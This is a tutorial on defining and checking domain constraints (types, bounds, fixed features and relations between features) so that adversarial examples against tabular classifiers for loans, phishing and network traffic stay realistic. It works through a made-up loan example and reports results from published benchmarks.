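# Writing and checking domain constraints for adversarial examples on tabular data

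## Why a changed table row can be impossible

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a loan as "will be repaid" or "will default", or a network connection as "normal" or "attack". In banking, medicine and network security, the input is often a row of a table, with one attribute in each column. Software turns that row into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and the classifier uses only those numbers.

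An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Testers make such inputs to learn how easily a model fails. They limit the change with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the greatest distance they allow between the original vector and the changed one, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

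This recipe was developed for images. When applied to tables, it can produce a row that stays well within the budget and flips the prediction, but describes something that cannot exist. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports a rather extreme case, in which HopSkipJump, an attack from the image literature, was run against a classifier of network traffic. One attribute, the state of the connection, is a category stored in several columns, of which exactly one contains a 1 and the rest contain 0 (a one-hot encoding). After the attack, those columns held values as high as 247,739.

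The attack had changed the prediction for 81.8% of the 1,000 rows. In a second version, Silva and colleagues removed impossible values by rounding the whole-number features and resetting the category columns so that each row had exactly one state again. This cut the figure to 42.9%. Even 42.9% overstates the attack's success, because they checked features one at a time and left dependencies between them to future work.

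### From real objects to vectors

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), a paper on Android malware. The problem space Z contains real objects, such as programs, web pages and loans, and the feature space contains the vectors that represent them. A feature mapping φ converts an object z into its vector x = φ(z). The constraint set Ω contains all the rules that a feature vector must satisfy to be valid.

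Any vector that φ computes from a real object satisfies Ω "by construction", as Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, put it. The reason is not deep. A lender calculates the monthly instalment from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so those four numbers already agree in every loan on the books. A number of accounts comes from counting accounts, so it is whole and it is not negative. The mapping φ only copies such facts into the vector. (The argument assumes that Ω states the facts correctly. A rule that somebody got wrong will reject genuine loans, which is why rules need testing on real data.)

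A vector produced by an attack has no such guarantee. The attack starts at a point that φ computed from a loan, adds a number to each coordinate, and arrives at a point that φ might not compute from any loan. Pierazzi and colleagues note that φ is usually not onto, which means that some vectors do not correspond to any object.

How likely an arbitrary step is to land on such a vector depends on the kind of rule. An inequality can still hold after a small change. If a borrower has 8 open accounts out of 20 in total, small changes to either count keep the first below the second. The instalment formula, however, is an exact equation. It confines valid loans to a curved surface in the feature space, and a step in a random direction almost always leaves that surface.

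Simonetto and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard image attack that moves the input step by step in the direction that raises the model's error, against a neural network trained on LCLD, a dataset they built from the public records of the loan platform Lending Club. The attack fooled the network on 22.20% of 4,000 loans, but none of the altered rows satisfied the constraints. They then used a mathematical solver to search for the nearest valid row within the budget. This gave valid rows for 2.43% of the loans, but none of those rows still fooled the network.

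Almost none of this applies to images. A pixel is a number between 0 and 255, and any grid of such numbers is an image, so the only rule to enforce is the range. Clipping pixel values to that range is enough, as *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) points out in its comparison with tables. If the attack budget is small enough, a person also sees the changed picture as the same picture. In a table, a small change can still alter what the row means. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose status goes from "employed" to "unemployed", a change to one feature that makes the applicant a different risk.

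### The problem in symbols

The remedy is to make validity part of the definition. In the form that Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use, with h(x) standing for the class that the classifier assigns to x and y for the correct class, the task is to find a change δ such that

h(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  and  x + δ ⊨ Ω.

The problem is to find a change to the row that makes the classifier wrong, is no larger than the budget, and leaves a row that satisfies every rule. The sign ⊨ comes from logic and is read as "satisfies". Without the last condition, this is the ordinary image problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* still uses the same three conditions, with a general cost in place of the norm.

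Pierazzi and colleagues write δ ⊨ Ω, which applies the rules to the change, whereas the version above applies them to the resulting row. Some rules fit the first form better. For example, "this feature must not change" is a rule about δ and can't be checked from the altered row alone. The usual solution is to let rules also refer to the original row's values, so that the second form covers every rule.

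### Four families of rule, and one loan

Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules in Ω into four families. A type rule fixes what kind of value a feature takes, such as a whole number for an age in years. Bounds set the feature's lowest and highest values, perhaps 0 and 120 for that age. Immutability means that the attacker cannot change a feature, such as a patient's blood group. A relation constraint links two or more features. For example, a web address must be at least as long as the host name inside it. Type rules and bounds each concern a single feature and are together called structure constraints.

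A made-up loan will serve as the illustration from here on. The borrower takes 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months. With L for the amount, r for the monthly rate and t for the number of months, the standard repayment formula is

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1),

which gives 332.14 dollars a month. The borrower has 8 open accounts out of 20 in total, and rents a home. The table sets this row beside an altered version that breaks one rule from each family.

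| Feature | Original | Altered | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount (dollars) | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Monthly interest rate | 1% | 0.9% | Immutability: the lender sets the rate |
| Term (months) | 36 | 36 | |
| Monthly instalment (dollars) | 332.14 | 330.00 | Relation: it does not follow from amount, rate and term |
| Open accounts | 8 | −1 | Bounds: a count cannot be negative |
| Total accounts | 20 | 20 | |
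| Home ownership (rent, mortgage, own) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | Type: the row names no single category |

The instalment of 330.00 is wrong at either rate, since the formula gives 326.44 at 0.9%. The −1 for open accounts satisfies the rule "open accounts ≤ total accounts" because it is below the total of 20, so only the lower bound on open accounts excludes it.

The altered row is also close to the original. We can measure the distance after rescaling every column so that its range has length 1. If open accounts span 90, the monthly rate 2 percentage points and the instalment 1,500 dollars (these ranges are invented too), the changes are 0.1 for the accounts, 0.05 for the rate, about 0.001 for the instalment, and 0.1 in each of two home-ownership columns. The L2 distance is then 0.18. Simonetto and colleagues allowed 0.2 in their attacks on LCLD, so a tester who looked only at the distance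 would accept this row.

Which features count as immutable depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to change. The illustration fixes only the rate, following Simonetto and colleagues, who froze the 19 LCLD features under the lender's control. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, uses a stricter rule, under which a borrower may influence the amount, term, purpose or stated income but cannot edit credit bureau records. Under that rule, the two account counts would also be fixed.

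A real constraint set is longer than this one but still manageable. For the 47 input features of LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues list 94 bounds, the 19 immutable features and 10 relations, including the instalment formula. Seven of the relations are non-linear.

### What happens when a test leaves the rules out

Counting impossible rows as successes makes a model look weaker than it is. Discarding them after the attack can be just as misleading, because it can make the model look stronger than it is. Zeng and colleagues compared this filtering with building the rules into the attack, using Lending Club data and the same model, attack budget and random seeds. Filtering left an average of 3.7 valid rows with a changed prediction. The average rose to 2,832.3 when they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack and froze the features a borrower cannot change.

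The model was equally fragile both times. An attack that ignores the instalment formula hardly ever produces a consistent loan, so almost nothing passed the filter, and a reader who saw only the 3.7 might conclude that the model was safe. Finding out what a realistic borrower could do therefore requires rules that a program can apply both during the attack and after it.

### How often research handles each family

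Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, published or posted between 2018 and 2024, that propose attacks on tabular models. Of these, 44 deal with feasibility in some way, but it is uncommon for a study to cover all the rules. The review's counts follow, with type rules and bounds grouped together as "structure".

| Rules the study enforces | Studies (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Structure (types and bounds) | 38 |
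| Mutability | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

About a quarter of the studies cover every type of constraint. Relations between features are covered least often, even though an unconstrained attack on loan data breaks them almost at once. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of relations, which seems right, because a range can come straight from the data, while a repayment formula has to come from someone who knows about loans.

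The figure of 28 also makes the field look slightly better than it is, because only 19 of those studies enforce explicit relations. Fourteen of the 19 took the relations from domain knowledge, and five extracted them from data automatically. Thirteen studies, including a few of the 19, use implicit methods. These mostly involve training a generative model to imitate the data, in the hope that its output will respect the relations without explicit enforcement. However, the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the rows from such generators can violate the constraints.

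The gap remains. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests large pretrained models on network-intrusion data but still lets the attacker change every feature. It recommends that future evaluations enforce mutability, type, range and cross-feature rules.

Enforcing the constraints on the loan takes several steps, and the order matters. Someone first declares each feature's type, the values it may take and whether it must stay fixed. They then write the relations between features as formulas and translate each formula into something an attack or a checker can compute, such as a number that is zero when the instalment is correct and grows as the error grows. Next they decide which rules are hard, so that breaking one makes the row invalid, and which are soft and allow some slack. They then need to test the rules on genuine loans, which should pass, and on impossible ones, which should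 fail, before it is worth checking generated rows and reporting what share passes.

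## Declaring types, value ranges and fixed features

A constraint set starts from a feature table, which has one line for each attribute. The line gives the attribute's type, its permitted values, how software encodes it as numbers, who controls it, and in which direction it may change. Most of this information already exists. In *CaFA*, a system for attacking tabular models, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) note that types and permitted values usually follow from the way developers defined the features. Someone still has to write them down, because a trained classifier will accept any list of numbers of the right length.

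Here is the table for the loan. The loan and the limits on its amount are invented. "Total accounts" means every account the borrower has ever held, including closed ones.

| Feature | Type | Permitted values | Encoding | Who controls it | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Continuous | 1,000 to 40,000 dollars | One number | Borrower | Up or down |
| Monthly interest rate | Continuous | Above 0% | One number | Lender | None |
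| Term | Ordered category | 36 or 60 months | One number | Borrower | Either value |
| Monthly instalment | Continuous | Above 0 dollars | One number | Lender's software | Only by recalculation |
| Open accounts | Integer | 0, 1, 2, … | One number | Borrower, by opening and closing accounts | Up or down |
| Total accounts | Integer | 0, 1, 2, … | One number | Borrower, by opening accounts | Up only |
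| Home ownership | Unordered category | Rent, mortgage, own | Three one-hot columns | Borrower | Any category |

A simpler public example comes with TabularBench, a benchmark for comparing how well tabular models resist attack (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, *Tabular Bench*). Its documentation, *Datasets*, published under the group's serval-uni-lu account, describes a file with one line for each column of the data. Each line gives the feature's type (integer, real number, category or date), its lowest and highest accepted values, and whether the attacker can modify it. Relations between features go into a separate program file.

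Those four entries are enough for the interest rate, but not for some of the other features. A minimum of 36 and a maximum of 60 would wrongly allow a term of 48. A yes or no under "mutable" cannot express that a total can only rise, or that the borrower cannot edit an instalment but it changes whenever the amount does. These rules have to go among the relations, so a reader who opens only the feature table will miss them.

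### Types

A continuous feature can take any value within its range, while an integer feature can take only whole numbers. An ordered category has a list of ranked values with none in between, such as credit grades from A to G. An unordered category has a list without a ranking, such as rent, mortgage and own.

The distinction matters even for numeric features such as the loan term, which is either 36 or 60 months. If the term is declared an integer and the attack's output is rounded, 47.8 becomes 48, which this lender does not offer. Declaring the term an ordered category with two values excludes 48. Simonetto and colleagues get the same result with a formula, "term = 36 or term = 60", which they place among the relations.

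Image attacks treat every input as continuous, but features in tables often are not. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their system on three public datasets covering phishing pages, bank marketing and personal income. Of the 34 features they used, 16 are categorical, 14 are ordinal (their word for features such as counts) and only four are continuous. They give the example of a phishing feature that is 1 if a web page uses the "mailto" function and 0 if it does not. An attack can easily set this feature to 0.5, but it is unclear what page would have that value.

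Choosing the wrong type can also add false information. If home ownership is stored as 1 for rent, 2 for mortgage and 3 for own, the model receives mortgage as a midpoint between renting and owning, and an attack can stop at 1.5, which matches no category. One-hot encoding avoids the false ranking but requires an extra rule that exactly one of the three columns equals 1.

### The one-hot rule

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, an attack framework for network-security models, write this rule in two parts. For a category with k columns,

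xⱼ ∈ {0, 1} for every j,  and  x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ = 1.

The borrower who rents, with the values (1, 0, 0), satisfies both parts.

A gradient attack breaks the rule at its first step. The gradient g gives, for each column separately, how fast the model's error grows as that column rises. A common form of PGD uses only the sign of g and moves every column by the same amount α:

x′ = x + α · sign(g).

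Suppose α is 0.1 and the signs for the three columns are −, + and +. The step gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which breaks both parts of the rule. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 changes nothing, since all three values are already inside it. Ten such steps with the same signs give (0, 1, 1). Every value is 0 or 1 again, but the sum is 2, which would mean that the borrower both has a mortgage on the home and owns it outright.

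Checking that the values sum to 1 isn't enough either. With the signs −, + and −, taking the step and then clipping gives (0.9, 0.1, 0), the values in the altered loan shown earlier. These sum to 1 but don't encode a category.

Many modellers drop one column of a one-hot group because the others determine it, and the remaining columns must then sum to at most 1, not exactly 1. If only "rent" and "mortgage" remain, a borrower who owns a home outright has (0, 0), and a checker that requires a sum of exactly 1 would reject every such borrower in the data. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that an all-zero group can be genuine in such data, but they count it as invalid because an attack cannot distinguish a real zero from one that stands for a dropped column. A checker can apply the correct rule if the encoding column of the feature table records which category, if any, has no column of its own.

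The encoding also affects the perturbation budget. Changing home ownership from rent to mortgage changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. Simonetto and colleagues allow an L2 distance of up to 0.5 in their 2024 attack. If the distance includes one-hot columns without rescaling them, that budget rules out every change of category, even those the feature table permits. A tester could then report that a model is robust to false statements about home ownership without having tested any.

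Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this by applying their distance limit only to ordered features and separately keeping the number of changed features low. For one-hot columns, their attack adds up the gradient for each category over successive steps and switches the whole group to the category with the largest total, rather than nudging the columns. This keeps the group valid after every step.

### Where the limits come from

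Some limits follow from what a feature means. A share, for instance, lies between 0 and 1. In the network data that Chernikova and Oprea use, a packet carries at most 1,500 bytes. Other limits come from an organisation's own rules, such as the smallest and largest loan it offers. Both kinds of limit also hold for unseen rows, provided the units match. If a share is stored as a percentage, its upper limit is 100 instead of 1.

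Many features have no such limit, at least at the upper end. The definition of "total accounts", for example, doesn't imply a maximum. The usual shortcut is to copy the smallest and largest values from the training data. Simonetto and colleagues did this for the Lending Club loans, which gave them 94 bounds, a minimum and a maximum for each of the 47 columns.

A genuine new row can fall outside limits of this kind, and how often this happens depends on the number of training rows. If the n training rows and the new row are random draws from the same population, each of the n + 1 values of a feature is equally likely to be the largest. The new value therefore exceeds the training maximum with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), and the same bound applies to falling below the minimum. With 94 limits and about 915,000 training loans, the chance that a genuine loan breaks at least one limit is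 at most 94/915,001, or roughly 1 in 10,000. The expected number of such loans in the test set of 305,000 is at most about 31.

Copying limits from the data looks harmless for a table this large, but it is riskier for small ones. The phishing dataset in TabularBench has 63 features and roughly 8,600 rows for training and validation, so limits copied from those rows could exclude up to 1.5% of genuine web addresses.

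The calculation also assumes that new rows resemble old ones, which is often false. Lenders raise their maximum loan, and incomes grow with inflation. Chernikova and Oprea used CTU-13, a set of network traffic recordings from a Czech university in which some computers belong to a botnet (a group of infected machines controlled by an attacker). To keep the test independent, they trained on two recordings and tested on a third, but they took the ranges of continuous features from the training data. Traffic in a new recording may fall outside those ranges. A tester who applies such limits strictly will rule out some attacks that would work in practice, making the model look safer than it is.

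An outlier causes the opposite problem, a limit that is too loose. Suppose the largest genuine number of total accounts in the training data is 150, but a clerk once typed 15,000. The copied limit is then 15,000, and a row with 9,000 accounts passes the check. One bad record out of 915,000 is enough, because a maximum depends on a single row.

The typing error can also enlarge the budget. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide each change by the length of the feature's range, and in their main experiments they allow a change of one thirtieth of that length. If the range comes from the observed extremes, this permits a change of five accounts without the typing error and 500 with it. Even a tester who has a sound limit from a definition should therefore check which range the software uses for scaling.

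Replacing the maximum with a high percentile removes the outlier but also excludes genuine rows, and these exclusions add up across features. A limit at the 99.9th percentile excludes one genuine value in a thousand, so 47 such limits can exclude up to 4.7% of genuine rows. A limit somewhat above the largest credible value usually excludes fewer genuine rows, but setting it requires someone who knows which values are credible.

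Dyrmishi and colleagues describe work by Sheatsley and colleagues that narrows the observed limits further by setting a separate range for each class. A changed row must stay within the range observed for its own class, which is meant to keep its true class from changing along with its features. But each limit is then based on fewer rows. In the version of CTU-13 that Simonetto and colleagues use, only 0.74% of the 143,000 training rows are botnet traffic, so the 1,512 limits for that class, two for each of 756 features, would have to come from about 1,060 rows.

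It is worth recording beside each limit whether it comes from a definition, a business rule or the data. A row that breaks a definition is impossible, but one that exceeds an observed maximum may only be unusual.

### Fixed features are a rule about two rows

Suppose an attack lowers the interest rate on the loan from 1% to 0.9% a month and recalculates the instalment as 326.44 dollars. The new row has the right types, stays within every range and satisfies the repayment formula. Another borrower could have this loan. The row is invalid only because it changes the interest rate of the original loan.

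With x for the original row and x′ for the changed one, the rule for an immutable feature i is

x′ᵢ = xᵢ.

Simonetto and colleagues use a constraint language that expresses such rules with two symbols for each feature, one for its current value and one for its original value.

Fixed features are easy to enforce during an attack, since the software only has to leave them out of every step. Checking afterwards that they haven't changed requires matching each changed row to its original. If a tester saves the changed rows without identifiers, then shuffles them or deletes the failures, the check becomes impossible. Silva and colleagues require every attack in their tool to return its rows in the original order, so that the tool can compare each row with its source. An identifier in each row also allows this comparison, even after some rows are removed.

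### One-way features

Some features may move, but only in one direction. Simonetto and colleagues include such a rule for CTU-13, where the attacker may not reduce the number of connections. In symbols,

x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ,

which again needs both rows. The reason lies in how the attacker works. Chernikova and Oprea assume an attacker who controls an infected computer and wants its traffic to pass as harmless. The malicious connections have to stay, or the attack loses its purpose, and the attacker has no access to the monitor that keeps the logs. What remains is to send extra traffic.

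Because the attacker can only add records, the permitted directions for many other features follow. Adding a connection can raise the maximum bytes per connection but not lower it, and can lower the minimum but not raise it. Totals of bytes, packets and time can't fall, because every connection contributes zero or more. An average can move either way, depending on whether the new connection's value is above or below it.

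The loan has a feature of the same kind, total accounts. It includes closed accounts, so a borrower can raise it from 20 to 21 by opening a card but cannot lower it back to 20 by closing one. If the table marked total accounts simply as changeable, an attack could lower the number, erasing part of the borrower's credit history.

### Three reasons for fixing a feature

Dyrmishi and colleagues define immutable features as those that cannot change by nature, that the attacker has no practical way to alter, or that would cost too much to alter. A "no" in the mutable column doesn't show which of these reasons applies, and the reason matters when testing a different attacker, who may be able to alter some of these features.

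No attacker can change a person's real date of birth, but the feature is fixed only if the system verifies the date. On an online form, applicants type the date themselves and can lie. They can also lie about home ownership on the loan application if the lender does not verify it.

In the Lending Club data, 19 features are immutable because a borrower has no access to them. A dishonest employee of the lender might, so a test for insider fraud would need a different feature table for the same data.

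A third group of features is held fixed because they are expensive to change. Chernikova and Oprea also attacked a classifier of malicious web domains that uses 89 features. They let the attacker modify 31 and held the other 58 fixed, noting that features such as those built from the parameters in web addresses are harder to change. A well-funded attacker may still change them, so these features are candidates for a soft rule that penalizes changes instead of forbidding them.

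Access takes some care to judge, because an attacker who cannot edit a record may still be able to influence it. The attacker in the botnet example cannot edit the logs, but every connection the infected computer makes adds a line to them. Similarly, a borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's file but can close a credit card and wait for the file to change. Zeng and colleagues fix everything in the bureau record, which makes sense for a borrower filling in an application today. The loan table above leaves both account counts changeable, which suits a borrower with months to prepare.

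In CTU-13, 324 of the 756 features (43%) are immutable. The other 432 can change and describe the traffic that the infected computer sends. This division is partly a simplification, because Chernikova and Oprea assume that the outside computer at the other end of the new connections never answers, even though their attacker controls it too. An attacker who let it answer could probably change some of the 324 immutable features.

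Counts of fixed or modifiable features are hard to compare between studies, because they depend on the encoding as much as on the attacker. Chernikova and Oprea also trained a model on single connections instead of summaries for each port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic, such as web pages), and the same attacker could then modify three features: bytes sent, packets sent and duration. *Tabular Bench* lists the Lending Club data with 28 features, which become 47 columns after one-hot encoding. Nineteen fixed features would be 68% of the 28 but 40% of the 47. Studies should state whether they count the original features or the encoded columns.

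### Features that the system computes

The monthly instalment isn't fixed, and none of these reasons applies to it. It resembles a feature without access because the borrower cannot type it in, but the borrower can change it by requesting a different loan amount. If the borrower asks for 9,000 dollars instead of 10,000, the lender's software lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 298.93 dollars.

Declaring the instalment immutable is a mistake. If the constraint set includes the repayment formula, a loan of 9,000 dollars with the old instalment breaks it, and the checker rejects a request that any borrower could make. The model then seems to resist changes to the amount. If the set omits the formula, the row passes with an instalment that belongs to a different loan, and the tester counts an impossible row as valid. Declaring the instalment freely changeable is also a mistake, because an attack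 could then set it to 330 dollars without changing the amount.

A feature computed from other features needs its own status, "computed", with a pointer to the formula. If the file allows only "yes" or "no" for whether a feature can change, the workable choice is to mark the computed feature "yes" and include its equation among the relations. The attack can then overwrite the feature at every step with the value the equation gives, as the 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues does.

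Network data have many more computed features. Chernikova and Oprea group them into families that must change together, with one family for each port. Their attack first changes one representative feature, the number of packets sent, and then updates the rest. In their example, the attack adds a connection to port 443, used for secure web pages, that carries 87 packets and 112,404 bytes and lasts 432 seconds. The added connection, rather than any direct edit by the attacker, raises the port's totals for packets, bytes and time by those amounts and its connection count by one. It also raises the maximum number of bytes sent per connection if every earlier connection sent fewer.

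An attacker may not know that some features exist. Simonetto and colleagues point out in *Tabular Bench* that a credit applicant can alter some of the inputs, while the lender derives others through secret internal processing. This does not hinder an attacker in a real application, because the lender's software computes the hidden features from whatever the applicant submits. But a tester who changes feature vectors directly has to reproduce that computation.

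The interest rate is harder to handle than its entry in the loan table suggests, because strictly it is a computed feature too. Lenders often set it from the application itself, so a borrower who switches from 36 to 60 months may get a different rate. A tester who works for the lender can run the pricing software on each changed application and use the rate it returns. An outsider usually has no formula, so holding the rate at 1% is a reasonable substitute as long as the table marks it as an approximation.

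## Writing relations between features as formulas

A feature table describes one column at a time, so it can't express relations between columns, such as the rule that open accounts never exceed total accounts or the formula that ties the instalment to the amount, rate and term. These relations need a separate notation that is strict enough for a program to read. The notation below is the constraint language that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2021. The group used the same grammar in its 2024 attack on tabular models, and TabularBench offers a version in Python.

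### The grammar

A grammar lists the permitted ways to build long pieces of notation from short ones. This one has two lines:

ω ::= ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ ::= c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

The sign ::= means "takes one of these forms", and the vertical bar separates the forms. The letter ω (omega) stands for a formula, which is true or false of a given row. The letter ψ (psi) stands for an expression, whose value is a number.

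A formula takes one of four forms:

- Two formulas joined by ∧ ("and"), true if both are true.
- Two formulas joined by ∨ ("or"), true if at least one is true.
- A comparison of two expressions. The sign ⪰ looks like "greater than or equal to", but here it is a placeholder for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >.
- A feature f followed by a list of values, true if the feature equals one of them.

An expression can be a constant c, the current value of a feature f, or the value xᵢ that feature i had in the original row. It can also be two expressions joined by an arithmetic operator ⊕, which stands for +, −, * or /.

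Formulas can contain other formulas, so two lines are enough for rules of any length and cover all four families of rule. For the loan, "open ≥ 0" is a bound, "rate = x_rate" makes the rate immutable, "term ∈ {36, 60}" is a type rule and "open ≤ total" is a relation. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) use the last rule as their example from the credit data in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*.

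The grammar can only express "total is a whole number" by listing every value, so a column with a maximum of 150 needs a list from 0 to 150. In practice, the type column of the feature table is used instead to specify which features are whole numbers.

The small vocabulary is a compromise. Maxime Cordy, one of the designers, explained in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) that the language had to be expressive enough to state real rules while still letting an attack algorithm handle them efficiently. For every extra operator, the attack software needs a way to calculate how badly a row breaks a rule that uses it.

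### Taking one rule apart

The feature table already allows total accounts only to rise, but the two account counts are also linked. Opening an account adds one to both, while closing one lowers only the open count, so the open count never rises by more than the total does (assuming that nobody reopens a closed account). In the grammar, the two rules together are

(total ≥ x_total) ∧ (open − x_open ≤ total − x_total).

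Suppose an attack changes the loan from 8 open accounts out of 20 to 10 out of 21. A program splits the rule into smaller and smaller parts until only features, constants and original values remain. It then computes the value of each part, starting with the innermost.

| Piece of the rule | Form in the grammar | Value for the changed row |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rule | ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | False |
| total ≥ x_total | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | 21 ≥ 20, true |
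| open − x_open ≤ total − x_total | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | 2 ≤ 1, false |
| open − x_open | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| total − x_total | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | 21 − 20 = 1 |
| open, total | f | 10, 21 |
| x_open, x_total | xᵢ | 8, 20 |

The changed row satisfies "open ≤ total" and the one-way rule on the total, but it is impossible because a borrower who opens two accounts has 22 in total. A rule set with only the two simpler rules would accept it. Such gaps are easy to leave because each simple rule looks complete on its own.

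The printed grammar has no brackets, but anyone who mixes ∧ and ∨ needs them. For example, "term = 36 ∨ term = 60 ∧ amount ≥ 5,000" has two readings. If ∨ is evaluated first, every loan must be at least 5,000 dollars. If ∧ is evaluated first, the minimum applies only to 60-month loans, and a 36-month loan of 2,000 dollars is valid.

### If-then rules and negation

Many relations are conditional. The dataset documentation from serval-uni-lu describes seven rules of the form "if a > 0 then b > 0" for the phishing data. In one of them, a web address that contains "http" must also contain at least one slash.

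The grammar has no "if", but it doesn't need one. The rule fails in only one situation, when a is above zero and b is not. It therefore holds whenever a is not above zero or b is:

(a ≤ 0) ∨ (b > 0).

With a as the number of times "http" occurs and b as the number of slashes, the four possible cases are these.

| "http" (a) | Slashes (b) | a ≤ 0 | b > 0 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | True | False | Holds |
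| 0 | 3 | True | True | Holds |
| 1 | 2 | False | True | Holds |
| 1 | 0 | False | False | Broken |

A common mistake is to write (a > 0) ∧ (b > 0), which rejects every address without "http". Another is to reverse the condition to "if there is a slash, there is an http", which would reject the address in the table's second row.

The formula also depends on the type rules. An attack that treats counts as continuous may produce a row with a = 1 and b = 0.3. This row satisfies the formula's condition b > 0, but rounding b to 0 violates it. A checker should therefore apply the relation to the final, rounded row. Writing b ≥ 1 instead of b > 0 is safer still, because the two are equivalent for whole numbers but only b ≥ 1 excludes 0.3.

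The grammar has no "not" either. A writer can always remove a negation by pushing it inwards until it reaches a comparison, and then flipping the comparison. The opposite of < is ≥, the opposite of ≤ is >, and the opposite of = is ≠. On the way in, "and" becomes "or" and the reverse, because "not both" means that at least one is false. Suppose the lender never grants more than 30,000 dollars over 36 months. The removal takes two steps:

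not (amount > 30,000 ∧ term = 36)

becomes not (amount > 30,000) ∨ not (term = 36)

becomes (amount ≤ 30,000) ∨ (term ≠ 36).

Database designers often leave such rules in the original "never both" form, which they call a denial constraint. The flipped version is more convenient for attack software, but the table that Simonetto and colleagues use to turn formulas into penalties has no entry for ≠. A writer can replace a ≠ b with (a < b) ∨ (a > b) or, since the only terms here are 36 and 60, replace "term ≠ 36" with "term = 60".

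### Linear and non-linear rules

A rule is linear if it only multiplies features by constants, adds the results and compares the sum with a constant:

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_d f_d ≤ b.

"Open ≤ total" is linear because it can be written as open − total ≤ 0. An immutability rule is also linear, since the original value is a constant once the tester has chosen a row. A linear inequality cuts the feature space along a flat boundary and keeps one side. In a plane with open accounts on one axis and total accounts on the other, the points that satisfy open ≥ 0, open ≤ total and total ≤ 150 form a triangle.

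Linear rules joined by "and" always leave a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two valid points stays inside it. If two rows satisfy the inequality above, the left side at any point on the line between them is a weighted average of its values at those two rows. Both values are at most b, so the average is too. The same argument applies to every rule in the list.

Convexity helps an attack because moving in a straight line from one valid row to another never leaves the valid region. It also makes finding the nearest valid row to an invalid one a standard calculation, although the whole-number and category rules still complicate it.

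An "or" can split the region. One valid loan runs for 36 months and another for 60, but the loan halfway between them runs for 48, which the lender does not offer. (Not every "or" does this. The rule "amount ≤ 5,000 or amount ≤ 10,000" is just "amount ≤ 10,000".)

Products and ratios can make the valid region non-convex. Suppose the table had another column for the share of accounts that are open, with the rule share = open / total. A borrower with 8 of 20 accounts open has a share of 0.4, and a borrower with 2 of 40 open has a share of 0.05. The midpoint of these two rows has 5 open accounts, 30 in total and a share of 0.225. The correct share is 5/30, or about 0.167, so the midpoint is invalid. Some product constraints still give a convex region: for positive a and b, a·b ≥ 1 does, but a·b ≤ 1 does not.

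Some ratios are linear rules in disguise. The natural way to write the 1,500-byte packet limit in the botnet data is bytes / packets ≤ 1,500. Multiplying both sides by the number of packets gives

bytes ≤ 1,500 · packets,

which is linear. It also behaves well at zero, where it correctly says that no packets means no bytes. The connection described earlier, with 87 packets and 112,404 bytes, passes because 87 packets could carry up to 130,500. The step is safe only because a number of packets is never negative. Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

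Defenders can also use non-convex rules. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues added artificial features defined by an "exclusive or" (exactly one of two conditions holds) to give attackers more of these rules to satisfy. For the loan, such a feature could be a flag that is 1 if exactly one of "amount above 15,000" and "term is 60" is true. The flag starts at 0 and must change to 1 when the borrower switches to 60 months. The lender's software computes the flag for a real applicant, so any protection has to come from how the model uses the flag.

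### Rules from real datasets

Constraint sets vary across the datasets in TabularBench. The table lists each dataset's relations as Simonetto and colleagues describe them, although their published counts for the same dataset sometimes differ by one. The last column gives the accuracy of RLN, a neural network for tabular data, before and after the benchmark's standard attack, which had to respect the constraints. Accuracy here is the percentage of rows from the attacked class, such as phishing addresses, that RLN classified correctly.

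| Dataset | Features | Relations | RLN before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 28 | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) | 68.3% → 0.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 (7 linear, 7 if-then) | 94.4% → 10.8% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 30 (all linear) | 77.5% → 60.9% |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 756 | 360 (all linear) | 97.8% → 94.1% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 95.0% → 94.0% |

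The rules for loans, phishing addresses and botnet traffic include several described earlier, such as the instalment formula, the limit on a host name's length and the one-way rule on the number of connections.

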